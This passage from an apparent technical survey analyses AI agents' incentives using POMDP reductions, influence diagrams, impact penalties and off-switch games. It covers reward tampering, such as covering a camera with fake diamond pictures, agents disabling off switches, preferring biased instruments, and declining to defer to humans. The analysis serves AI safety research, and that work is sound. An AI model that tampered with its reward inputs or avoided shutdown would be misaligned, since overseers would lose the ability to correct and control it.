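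Including the robot's last action in the state solves the problem, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for each *go* that follows a *go* and each *wait* that follows a *wait*. The robot does best by choosing either action at the start and repeating it forever. So a record of actions isn't always irrelevant, and a rule that forbids goals from depending on it would exclude this task.

But some requirements can't be expressed even by a reward on complete histories. Suppose that the panel shows a person's instruction, 0 or 1, and the robot has just read it. The designer wants the robot's action to depend on the instruction, and will accept either going after a 0 and waiting after a 1, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, going is optimal after either reading, so a robot that ignores the instruction and always goes is also optimal. Each history contains only one of the two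 readings, so a reward on histories can't depend on whether the robot would have acted differently after the other.

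## Incentives to gain information and to influence variables

Someone applying an incentive concept can solve the decision problem twice, changing one thing the second time, and so compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. A reward on histories does not allow this comparison.

### What the panel is worth

Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define the value of information of a variable X as a difference between two optimal values:

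VoI(X) = V*(the agent observes X before it decides) − V*(it does not).

Suppose the panel robot earns 1 for each step in room A if w = 0, loses 1 for each step there if w = 1, earns nothing in room B, and loses 1 for each step it is off. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the robot never sees its rewards. It starts at B½. Its best plan is to read the panel, then go to A if the panel shows 0 and stay in B if it shows 1. If w = 0, it arrives in A two steps from now, and its rewards from then on have a discounted value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If w = 1, it earns nothing. The plan is worth 4.05.

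If someone disconnects the panel, no plan is worth more than 0, because a step in A earns 1 or −1 with even odds. Pressing the button in A doesn't help, since the robot is then equally likely to be off, losing 1 per step, or in A, earning 1 per step. The panel is therefore worth 4.05 to the robot.

The panel is worth less when the robot is fairly sure of w. If the probability that w = 1 is 0.3, the robot could earn 3.6 by going straight to A or 5.67 by reading the panel first, so the panel adds 2.07. Below a probability of 1/11, the panel adds nothing, because the robot would lose more by spending a step reading than it could gain from the information.

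The result also depends on the robot not seeing its rewards. If it did, it could go to A, look at one reward, and return to B if the reward was −1. This is worth ½ × 9 − ½ × 0.9, which is also 4.05, so the panel would add no value.

The value of information survives both reductions, because each preserves the optimal value of the problem with and without the panel. But calculating it requires two belief MDPs, one with the panel and one without. In a single belief MDP, the agent always sees the whole current state, so it has nothing left to learn about that state, and reading the panel is just another action with a random result. At B½, reading is worth 4.05 and waiting is worth 3.645, but the difference of 0.405 is only the value lost by reading one step later, which is a tenth of the panel's value.

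### Why the robot can't plan to mislead itself

The reward b·R seems to pay the robot for believing that it is in a good state, but Bayes' rule keeps the robot from exploiting this. Let b̄ again be the robot's prediction after action a, and b′ its belief after the next observation. If we multiply each possible b′ by the probability of the observation o that leads to it, the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels:

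Σ P(o | b, a) b′(s′) = Σ O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) = b̄(s′),

where both sums run over o. The expected next belief is the prediction. Since the reward is linear in the belief, the expected next reward is b̄·R, whatever the robot observes. An action can raise it only by changing the latent state.

Suppose the robot could replace the panel with a flattering one, which always shows 0 when w = 0 and shows 0 half the time when w = 1. The robot would then see a 0 with probability ¾, after which it would assign probability ⅔ to w = 0 and expect to earn ⅓ per step in A. After a 1, it would expect to earn −1 per step in A. Its average expected earnings per step in A are ¾ × ⅓ − ¼ × 1 = 0, the same as without any reading.

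The flattering panel is also less useful for choosing actions. With it, the robot's best plan is to keep reading until it has seen three 0s and then go to A, but to stay in B if it ever sees a 1. This plan is worth 2.87, compared with 4.05 for the accurate panel.

All of this assumes that the robot's software models its instruments correctly. Suppose someone has stuck a card reading 0 over the panel, and the software treats the panel as accurate. After one reading, the software assigns probability 1 to w = 0, and the robot goes to A and records a reward of 1 per step, although the true average is 0. A planner that relies on this software has no incentive to put up the card, because it predicts that the panel is equally likely to read 0 or 1 with or without the card. But a system that learns by trial and error from the recorded rewards could learn that putting up the card increases them.

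### Rewards for certainty and for ignorance

Some designers want to reward an agent for what it knows. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, give the example of a robot whose task is to find out where it is, not to reach a particular place. They use ρ-POMDPs, an extension of POMDPs that they credit to Araya-López and co-authors (2010). The reward in a ρ-POMDP can be any function of the current belief, the action and the next belief.

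If this function is convex in the belief, an observation never lowers the expected reward, and certainty becomes a goal in itself. Suppose the panel robot earns one minus the entropy of w in bits, which is 1 when it knows w and 0 at even odds. From A½, going to B and reading the panel is worth 8.1. Pressing the button reveals w one step sooner and is worth 9. The robot presses the button despite an even chance of being off for good, because the model continues to reward its certainty even when it is off.

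A concave reward gives the robot an incentive to avoid information. If its reward is the entropy of w, it never reads the panel or presses the button. Waiting forever has value 10, while finding out w on the first step has value 1.

We can also combine the two kinds of goal. Suppose the robot at B½ has the original rewards for being in A, B or off, plus a bonus of c per step for each bit of uncertainty about w. Reading at once is worth 4.05 + c and never reading is worth 10c, so the robot prefers not to know if c is above 0.45.

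With a latent reward function, free information never hurts the robot, because the robot can ignore it. Here a reading changes the robot's belief, and therefore the reward, even if the robot ignores the reading when it chooses its actions.

Goals that set a threshold are neither convex nor concave. Xuan and Wang study goals built from linear inequalities on beliefs, such as "the probability that w = 0 is at least 60%". Starting from B½, the robot reaches this goal half the time with the accurate panel and three quarters of the time with the flattering panel, where seeing one 0 makes it two-thirds sure that w = 0. So a robot with this goal has a reason to prefer the flattering panel, even though it fully understands the bias.

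How much an agent can gain this way depends on the threshold. If a source of information raises the robot's belief to 60% or more with probability q, then 0.6q can't exceed its initial belief of ½, so q is at most 5/6. For a threshold of 95% the limit is about 0.53, and for certainty it is ½, which the accurate panel already achieves.

Rewards for a change in belief create other incentives. Suppose a lever in the flat redrew w at random. A robot that earned a reward of 1 for each bit it learned, and lost nothing for bits it no longer knew, would alternate between pulling the lever and reading the panel. A robot rewarded for being certain would read the panel once and leave the lever alone.

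Planning with such rewards is also harder. Many planners represent a belief by a set of sampled states. A few samples may be enough to estimate an average reward, but a belief represented by a single sample looks perfectly certain. Benchetrit and colleagues note that in continuous problems, one earlier planner visits each new belief only once. Their planner returns to promising beliefs and adds samples each time. The computation needed for common entropy estimates grows with the square of the number of samples, so their planner updates the old estimate instead of starting again.

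### Four concepts from influence diagrams

Researchers often draw a causal influence diagram to study what an agent has reason to influence. Its nodes are variables, decisions and utilities, and its arrows show which variables directly affect others. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding.

This example covers a single decision by the panel robot, which is in B, has read the panel, and chooses whether to go to A, where its reward depends on w. The hidden bit affects the reading, which informs the decision, which determines the room. The room and w together determine the utility.

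Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for diagrams with one decision and prove a test for each that uses only the arrows. For two of the tests, we first remove the arrows into the decision from observations that can't help the agent.

| Concept | Question about a variable X | What the diagram must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better by observing X before it decides? | A connection from X to a utility the decision can affect, which remains once the decision and the other observations are known |
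| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could also choose how X is set? | A directed path from X to a utility in the trimmed diagram |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to some change in X? | A directed path from X to the decision in the trimmed diagram |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision's influence on X matter for utility? | A directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

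The reading has a value of information of ½ for the robot, because the best expected utility without it is 0. The hidden bit w has value of control, since a robot that could set w to 0 would always earn 1. It also has a response incentive, because the best decision changes when w does. The robot has an instrumental control incentive on the room, but not on w, since no arrow leads from its decision to w.

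The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a counterfactual. Let X_d be the value X would have taken under some other decision d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X took that value while everything else the decision affects stayed the same. There is an incentive on X if, after some observation, the expected values of U_{X_d} and U differ under every optimal policy. For example, after a reading of 0, the robot goes to A and earns 1. If the room were the one that would have resulted from waiting, the robot would earn 0.

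A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects grades through education, while gender affects neither the school nor grades. Every optimal predictor responds to race through the school, although adding race as an input would not improve its predictions. If the university removes the school from the predictor's inputs, the response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information.

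The diagrams can also guide a redesign. The recommender that earns reward for clicks may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because its posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward.

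These tests can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. If the required path is present, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, but the actual numbers may not.

### When one node contains the whole history

In a history MDP, the decision affects the next history, and the reward depends on that history. If we draw the history as one node, every decision that affects utility has a directed path to utility through that node. The history node therefore always meets the test for an instrumental control incentive, and we learn only that the agent may have a reason to influence what happens next. The click-based recommender and its redesigned version then have the same diagram.

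A latent state can cause this problem too. If we draw the robot's room and w as a single latent state, the path from the robot's decision to its utility runs through that state, although the robot can't change w. The test is useful only when the diagram has a separate node for each variable we want to ask about.

A diagram of the belief MDP also cannot show whether the robot is rewarded for latent states or for certainty, because the reward always depends on the belief. Suppose the robot at B½ has one step left. Reading changes its belief, so in both cases the diagram has a path from the decision through the belief to the reward. The counterfactual definition distinguishes the two cases. If we replace the belief the robot has after reading with the one it would have had after waiting, the expected latent reward stays at 0, while the reward for certainty falls from 1 to 0.

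However, even the counterfactual definition can give different answers before and after the reduction. Suppose someone could make the robot at A½ certain that w = 0 without changing anything else. Its reward would rise from 0 to 1 in the belief MDP but would still average 0 in the original problem, where the reward depends on the actual value of w. The reduction preserves what each policy achieves, but an instrumental control incentive also depends on what would happen if one variable changed on its own, which can differ between the two models. The concept therefore fails the test based on attainable lotteries. To keep the concept's meaning, the modeller has to fix the causal arrows as well as the outcomes.

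Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives a simpler example of the same dependence, which he credits to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner estimates the expected reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw it as an agent that maximises the actual reward, its action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so it may have an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If we instead treat only the component that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the incentive disappears. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the effect on the next state becomes a side effect. The physical system is the same in both drawings, and Carey points out that its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

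The value of information is more robust to merging nodes. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that if a variable has positive value of information in a detailed diagram, the merged node that contains it does too. The converse fails because a merged node with positive value may also contain variables that are useless to the agent. Their result requires the agent to have the same information at each decision in both diagrams, so an agent that sees one part of a merged node must see all of it. The latent state (A, 0) doesn't satisfy this condition, because the robot sees the room but not w.

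### Several decisions and what the agent remembers

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. Carey considers a combination lock that opens only if the agent enters a 9 twice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it enters a 9 first, but not if it enters an 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever it enters next. Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, according to whether it must be present for all policies at the other decisions, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. All four versions are absent if the one-decision test finds no path when we treat the other decisions as chance events.

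Van Merwijk and colleagues prove a complete test for the value of information in diagrams with several decisions, provided the diagram is soluble. Roughly, this means that the agent can choose its best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations always satisfies this condition. The test removes the arrows from observations that can't help, one at a time, because each removal may make another observation useless. If an arrow from a chance variable survives, some choice of probabilities and utilities for the diagram gives that variable positive value of information.

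The theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own decisions. If an agent's first choice depends on nothing hidden, the agent can settle it in advance and does not need to observe it later. But observing a past decision can be valuable to an agent that forgets. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which one decision-maker sees a coin toss and a second, who sees only the first one's choice, has to match the coin. If the first copies the coin, the second can always match it. Without seeing that choice, the second would match the coin only half the time.

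The rooms can act as a record for the panel robot in the same way. Suppose the robot has no memory or clock and responds only to what it currently sees. Starting in B, it can read the panel, go to A after a 0, and wait whenever it is in A. This is still worth 4.05, because the robot is in A only if the panel showed 0. But if it starts in A, it can't tell whether it has been to the panel yet. The best it can do is leave A with probability about ¼ at each step, which is worth 1.96, compared with 3.645 for a robot that remembers.

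The history MDP gives the agent perfect memory, so it satisfies the condition of van Merwijk and colleagues. The agent also has no reason to leave itself notes in the world. A modeller who studies a forgetful system as a history MDP will therefore miss that incentive.

Nobody has yet found a complete test for agents that forget. Carey and colleagues study the strongest known test and show that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. Whether the remaining conditions are necessary is still unknown.

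### Tampering with what the reward function sees

A designer who can't observe the latent state can't reward it directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines what may happen when the reward depends on observations instead. In its main example, an agent on a grid is meant to move diamonds to a goal area and earns reward for each diamond it appears to see there. The agent sees four squares at a time and can tape small pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera. It earns the most by covering its view of all four squares with these pictures and then facing the goal area.

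In the influence diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the relationship between world and observation to the reward, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on that relationship. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent also has a reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the information itself. It doesn't have this reason to keep the reward function's view clear when the reward function has its own camera.

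One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history. A history shows which deterministic policy the agent has followed so far, so the designer can reward the agent only while it follows a policy that performs the task. Shah used the same construction to show that any behaviour maximises some function of the history. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* accepts that this remedy has little practical use, because a designer who knew such a policy could program it directly.

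The other remedy, which the paper credits to Hibbard (2012), is to base the reward on the agent's belief. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera knows that the diamond isn't real, so its belief about the goal area doesn't improve. The remedy works only under several conditions:

- The reward function has to interpret the belief correctly. This is easy if the belief is a list of probabilities for known states, but harder if it is the internal state of a neural network.
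- The agent must have no reason to interfere with its predictive model. If one model writes "90% sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and an updated model writes it as (0.1, 0.9), a fixed reward function will reverse its verdict. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the update. The paper shows that an agent lacks this incentive if it plans as though its current model will guide all its later actions, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.
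- Observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, since a belief contains no information that the history lacks. In the diamond example, taping up a fifth picture makes all of them fall off, so a model that predicts future observations has to keep track of the real diamonds.

The shape of the reward also matters. The paper suggests that the reward function need only give reward when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. This sets a threshold on the agent's belief, so the agent can gain by choosing instruments that tend to give favourable readings, as the panel robot did with a threshold of 60%. A reward of the form b·R avoids this problem, and a threshold close to certainty nearly avoids it.

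The paper also considers agents that are uncertain about the intended reward function and learn about it from data that people provide. If the data contain information only about the reward function, and affect the world and the reward only through the agent's actions, the agent's only incentive regarding the data is to make them more informative. This incentive can still lead to harm, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates people about their preferences.

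## Impact penalties and deference to shutdown

Like the value of information, an impact penalty built from differences between optimal values survives both reductions if the goals behind it stay the same.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could attain

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. A designer may give an agent the wrong reward function and correct it only after the agent has broken something. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward function, which nobody has written down yet. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

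Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking a and then pursuing Rᵢ optimally. The agent maximises its main reward minus λ times the penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scale such as the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Relative reachability is the special case in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state and only losses count.

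Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in the value an agent could attain for auxiliary goals, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Avoiding shutdown would raise the value it could attain for most of these goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

Comparing the two options one step ahead can still miss most of the effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, and the agent has two chances to disable its off switch. If it does nothing at the first chance, an optimal policy for that goal would disable the switch at the second, so disabling it now changes the attainable value by only 1. Being off for good would change it by 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues therefore also test a version that compares the values after several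 more simulated steps of inaction, when the agent is on in one case and off in the other.

### When the auxiliary goals are latent

If the auxiliary goals are latent reward functions, each Qᵢ is the same whether the modeller uses histories or beliefs as states. The penalty is therefore the same, provided both models treat the same action as doing nothing.

We can use the panel robot's earlier reward, under which the panel was worth 4.05, as the only auxiliary goal. At B½, reading the panel incurs a penalty of 0.405, which is entirely the value lost by reading one step later. At A½, pressing the button is worth 0, because its two possible results cancel out. If the robot waits instead, it can still go to B and read the panel, which is worth 0.9² × 4.05 = 3.28. Pressing therefore incurs a penalty of 3.28, about eight times the penalty for reading. When beliefs were the targets of relative reachability,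 the penalty for pressing was only one and a half times the penalty for reading.

The penalty applies to reading because reading produces a gain. No latent goal makes reading worse than waiting at B½, so a penalty that counted only losses would never apply to it. Penalising gains is a safeguard against the agent avoiding shutdown, but it also penalises the agent for learning anything useful.

The penalty stays small because Qᵢ averages over what the panel might show. If the designer instead compared the outcome of each reading with waiting and then averaged the differences, the penalty would be ten times as large. The attainable value at B½ is 4.05, which rises to 9 if the panel shows 0 and falls to 0 if it shows 1. The average absolute change is 4.5, or 4.05 after discounting.

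### When the auxiliary goals are random

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, independently for each state. The agent moved through small gridworlds where it could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its off switch. With as few as five of these random goals, it avoided side effects that nobody had listed. They take this as evidence that the optimal values of different goals are correlated, so that protecting a few goals protects many others.

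That correlation disappears if the states are histories. In the regular history tree of a deterministic environment, every action except doing nothing has the same expected penalty, whatever it does to the world.

Chance makes this slightly worse. Suppose the robot is at A½ with one step left, and each next history has an independent value, uniform between 0 and 1. Ignoring the discount, going to B has an expected penalty of 1/3, the average gap between two such values. Pressing the button leads to one of two histories with even odds, and averaging their values lowers the expected penalty to 7/24. The expected penalty is therefore larger for walking to the next room than for risking permanent shutdown.

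The table compares the three ways of drawing random goals when there is no last step and γ is close to 1. It gives the expected penalty for one auxiliary goal, in reward per step.

| Independent uniform rewards on | Reading at B½ | Pressing at A½ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent states | 0 | 0.125 |
| Beliefs | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Histories | 0 | 0 |

When the states are histories, both penalties vanish because the robot can attain nearly the same reward per step from any history, even when it is off. When the states are beliefs, reading incurs a penalty because it rules out A½ and B½.

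Adjusting λ can't fix this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets λ during operation using conformal methods, statistical techniques that adjust a threshold based on past errors, and obtains guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But if every action has the same expected penalty, a larger λ makes the agent act less often without making it choose less harmful actions.

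### A version defined on beliefs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts the penalty to beliefs as part of a reward meant to make an agent corrigible. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the agent off. Its reward is a weighted sum of five terms, for waiting, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are meant to stop the agent from sacrificing an earlier term for a later one.

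The impact penalty is

(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|,

where b is the belief before the agent's move, b′ is the belief after the move and the human's answer, and each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ gives every latent state a value between 0 and 1. No optimal values appear in it. It measures how much the agent's picture of the world has changed, while the original measures how much the agent's abilities have changed.

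For the panel robot, let u be 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere. At A½, the penalty is 1 for going to B and ½ on average for pressing the button, although the robot can come back from B and can't come back from being off. If u is instead 1 when w = 1 and 0 otherwise, and we treat the panel's reading like the human's answer, the penalty for reading the panel is ½ whatever it shows. The theorems allow any choice of uᵢ, so a designer could choose functions that measure what is still attainable from each latent state. That would stop the penalty from being larger for the reversible move than for the irreversible one, but the agent would still be penalized for learning, because b′ would still include whatever it had just learned.

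The term for the off switch uses the same formula, with u equal to 1 if the switch works. As written, this term is always 0. Nayebi counts the switch as working if waiting and then being told to stop leads to a shutdown state, but defines the shutdown states to include every state reached in that way, so the switch works by definition. Defining shutdown independently of the switch would fix this.

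According to the first theorem, every optimal policy in a single round waits for the human, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. Waiting scores 1 on the first term and any other move scores −1. The weight on that term is large enough that switching from any other move to waiting is an improvement, even if every other term gets worse. Since the first term depends only on the agent's move, the claim about waiting holds however the human and the agent divide the information between them, and whether the states are beliefs or histories. The claim about impact is weaker, because the proof assumes that the agent can always find a message that leads to no penalty. There may be no such message if the human approves an action that changes something the uᵢ measure.

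Another theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors. If the learned reward is within a fixed distance of the correct one on every history and the agent plans almost optimally, the theorem bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact. The abstract uses mean squared error instead, which is a weaker condition because a small average error allows large errors on rare histories. Testing can't easily rule out those large errors, because no history occurs twice.

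The proof also needs the gain from correcting one bad move to exceed anything the agent could lose in later rounds. Nayebi says that a suitable choice of weights achieves this if γ is below 1/3 at best, and recommends clipping the rewards otherwise. The limit is in fact stricter:

- The gain from correcting a move with too much impact is at most the fourth weight, α₄.
- The possible later loss is at least 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the first four weights, and the required gaps make that sum more than 4.5α₄.
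- So γ has to be below 1/10, which means the agent gives almost no weight to anything after the current round.

Clipping every round's reward shrinks the gain along with the later losses, so it can't extend this argument to γ of ½ or more.

The theorem's guarantee of benefit to the human is vacuous over many rounds. It requires the worst-case expected task reward to be at least the maximum possible reward, so the two must be equal and the formula allows no error. The single-round version is more useful. It relies on a result in Carey's thesis that an AI system can't harm its overseer, in expectation, if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Vigilance matters because deference gives no protection if the human approves everything. In one of Nayebi's examples, such a human gets −2 from a fully corrigible agent, whereas switching it off would have given −1.

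### Why a robot might let itself be switched off

Nayebi's agent waits because it is rewarded for waiting, whereas the robot that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) waits because the human's decision gives it information.

The robot tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing what that utility is. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human who knows U lets it proceed exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting immediately or switching itself off.

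For example, suppose U is 3 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.7, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2.7, because the human stops the action when it would do harm. The robot gains 1 by deferring, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value. The human's answer works like the panel, except that the human also carries out the decision. If U were already known, the answer would add no information, so waiting would be no better than choosing correctly alone.

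The human's answer also has to depend on U. If the human let the robot proceed with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting would be worth p times the average of U, which is never better than the better of acting and switching off. Mistakes have a milder effect. If the human gave the wrong answer with probability e, waiting would be worth 2.7 − 3.7e in the example, so it would remain the best choice if e was below about 0.27. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler's use of an off switch would be little evidence of whether the car was driving badly.

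This game fits the belief reduction well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) has Nature draw the unknown utility at random before play begins, so the utility is part of the latent state, as w is in the panel problem. An agent that can never learn more about its reward function can replace the possible reward functions with their average, but the robot can't, because the human's answer will change its belief.

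### When each side knows something different

The argument so far assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Nature draws a state, and the human and the AI each receive a private observation that may depend on it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human decides whether the action goes ahead. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

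In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with even odds, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, again with even odds, and only the AI knows which. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays as follows:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

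If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code would have an expected payoff of −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0, the expected payoff would be 2, so she allows it. Overall, always waiting has an expected payoff of 1.

The AI and the human do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code has an average payoff of 1. When the AI waits, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she allows it only on version 2.0, and the average payoff for modern code is 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. So an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does better by not deferring to her.

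This requires both the human and the AI to have private information. If the human's observation contains everything relevant in the AI's, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait, and if the AI's observation contains everything relevant in the human's, some optimal pair has it never wait. Garber and colleagues find cases where the AI defers less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Making the AI less informed can also make it wait less.

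Garber and colleagues argue that these policies can be a concern even though they maximise the shared payoff, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people want. If people value being able to stop the system for reasons that the payoff doesn't capture, the policy with the highest payoff may not be the one they should choose. The model also has only one round, and asking the human carries no penalty.

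### Why one agent's belief is not enough

The belief reduction applies here only after the modeller fixes the human's policy, as with the person who had read the panel. Garber and colleagues use this step to analyse a human who decides from her own observation and ignores what the AI's waiting might tell her. The AI then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so giving it more information never lowers the expected payoff. Showing the human more of the state can lower it, in one of their examples from 1/2 to 1/3.

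The file example shows what goes wrong without a fixed human policy. Suppose the AI sees legacy code and so gives each version a probability of ½. If the human allows code only on version 2.0, waiting is worth −0.5 and running the code is worth 1. If she allows code only on version 1.0, running it is still worth 1 but waiting is worth 1.5. The AI's belief about the version and the code is the same in both cases, but its best action changes from running the code to waiting.

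The modeller might try to get around this by solving for each player in turn, holding the other's policy fixed, but this can get stuck at a suboptimal pair of policies. Suppose the human allows code only on version 1.0, and the AI waits on legacy code and switches itself off on modern code. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, but the expected payoff is just 0.75.

A joint reduction has to start from common information, meaning what both players know and know that they share. We can imagine a coordinator who has only this information and gives each player a rule for what to do after each possible private observation. The coordinator can't just tell the AI to run the code, because that decision should depend on the type of code, which the coordinator hasn't seen. In the file example, the AI has nine possible rules and the human has four, so comparing all 36 pairs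 finds the best one. The players don't need an actual coordinator if they can agree on the rules beforehand.

In the resulting belief MDP, a state is a probability distribution over the latent state and both players' private information, given the common information. An action is a pair of rules, one for each player. The single-agent version requires that the probability of each observation not depend on the policy, but what the human learns from the AI's waiting depends on when the AI would have waited. Under the best pair of rules, for example, waiting shows that the code is modern. Including the AI's rule in the action solves this problem, because Bayes' rule then applies again.

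The drawback is a very large set of actions. With ten possible observations for each player, a single round has 3¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ pairs of rules, or about 60 million. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. Games with many rounds are harder still, because each player's rule must cover every private history.

The joint reduction also changes whose incentives the model describes. Deferring becomes a feature of a rule, such as "run legacy code and wait on modern code", rather than an action. POWER or empowerment computed in this MDP would describe the human and the AI acting together. To find what the AI alone has reason to do, the modeller must fix the human's rule again, and the answer may depend on which rule is chosen.
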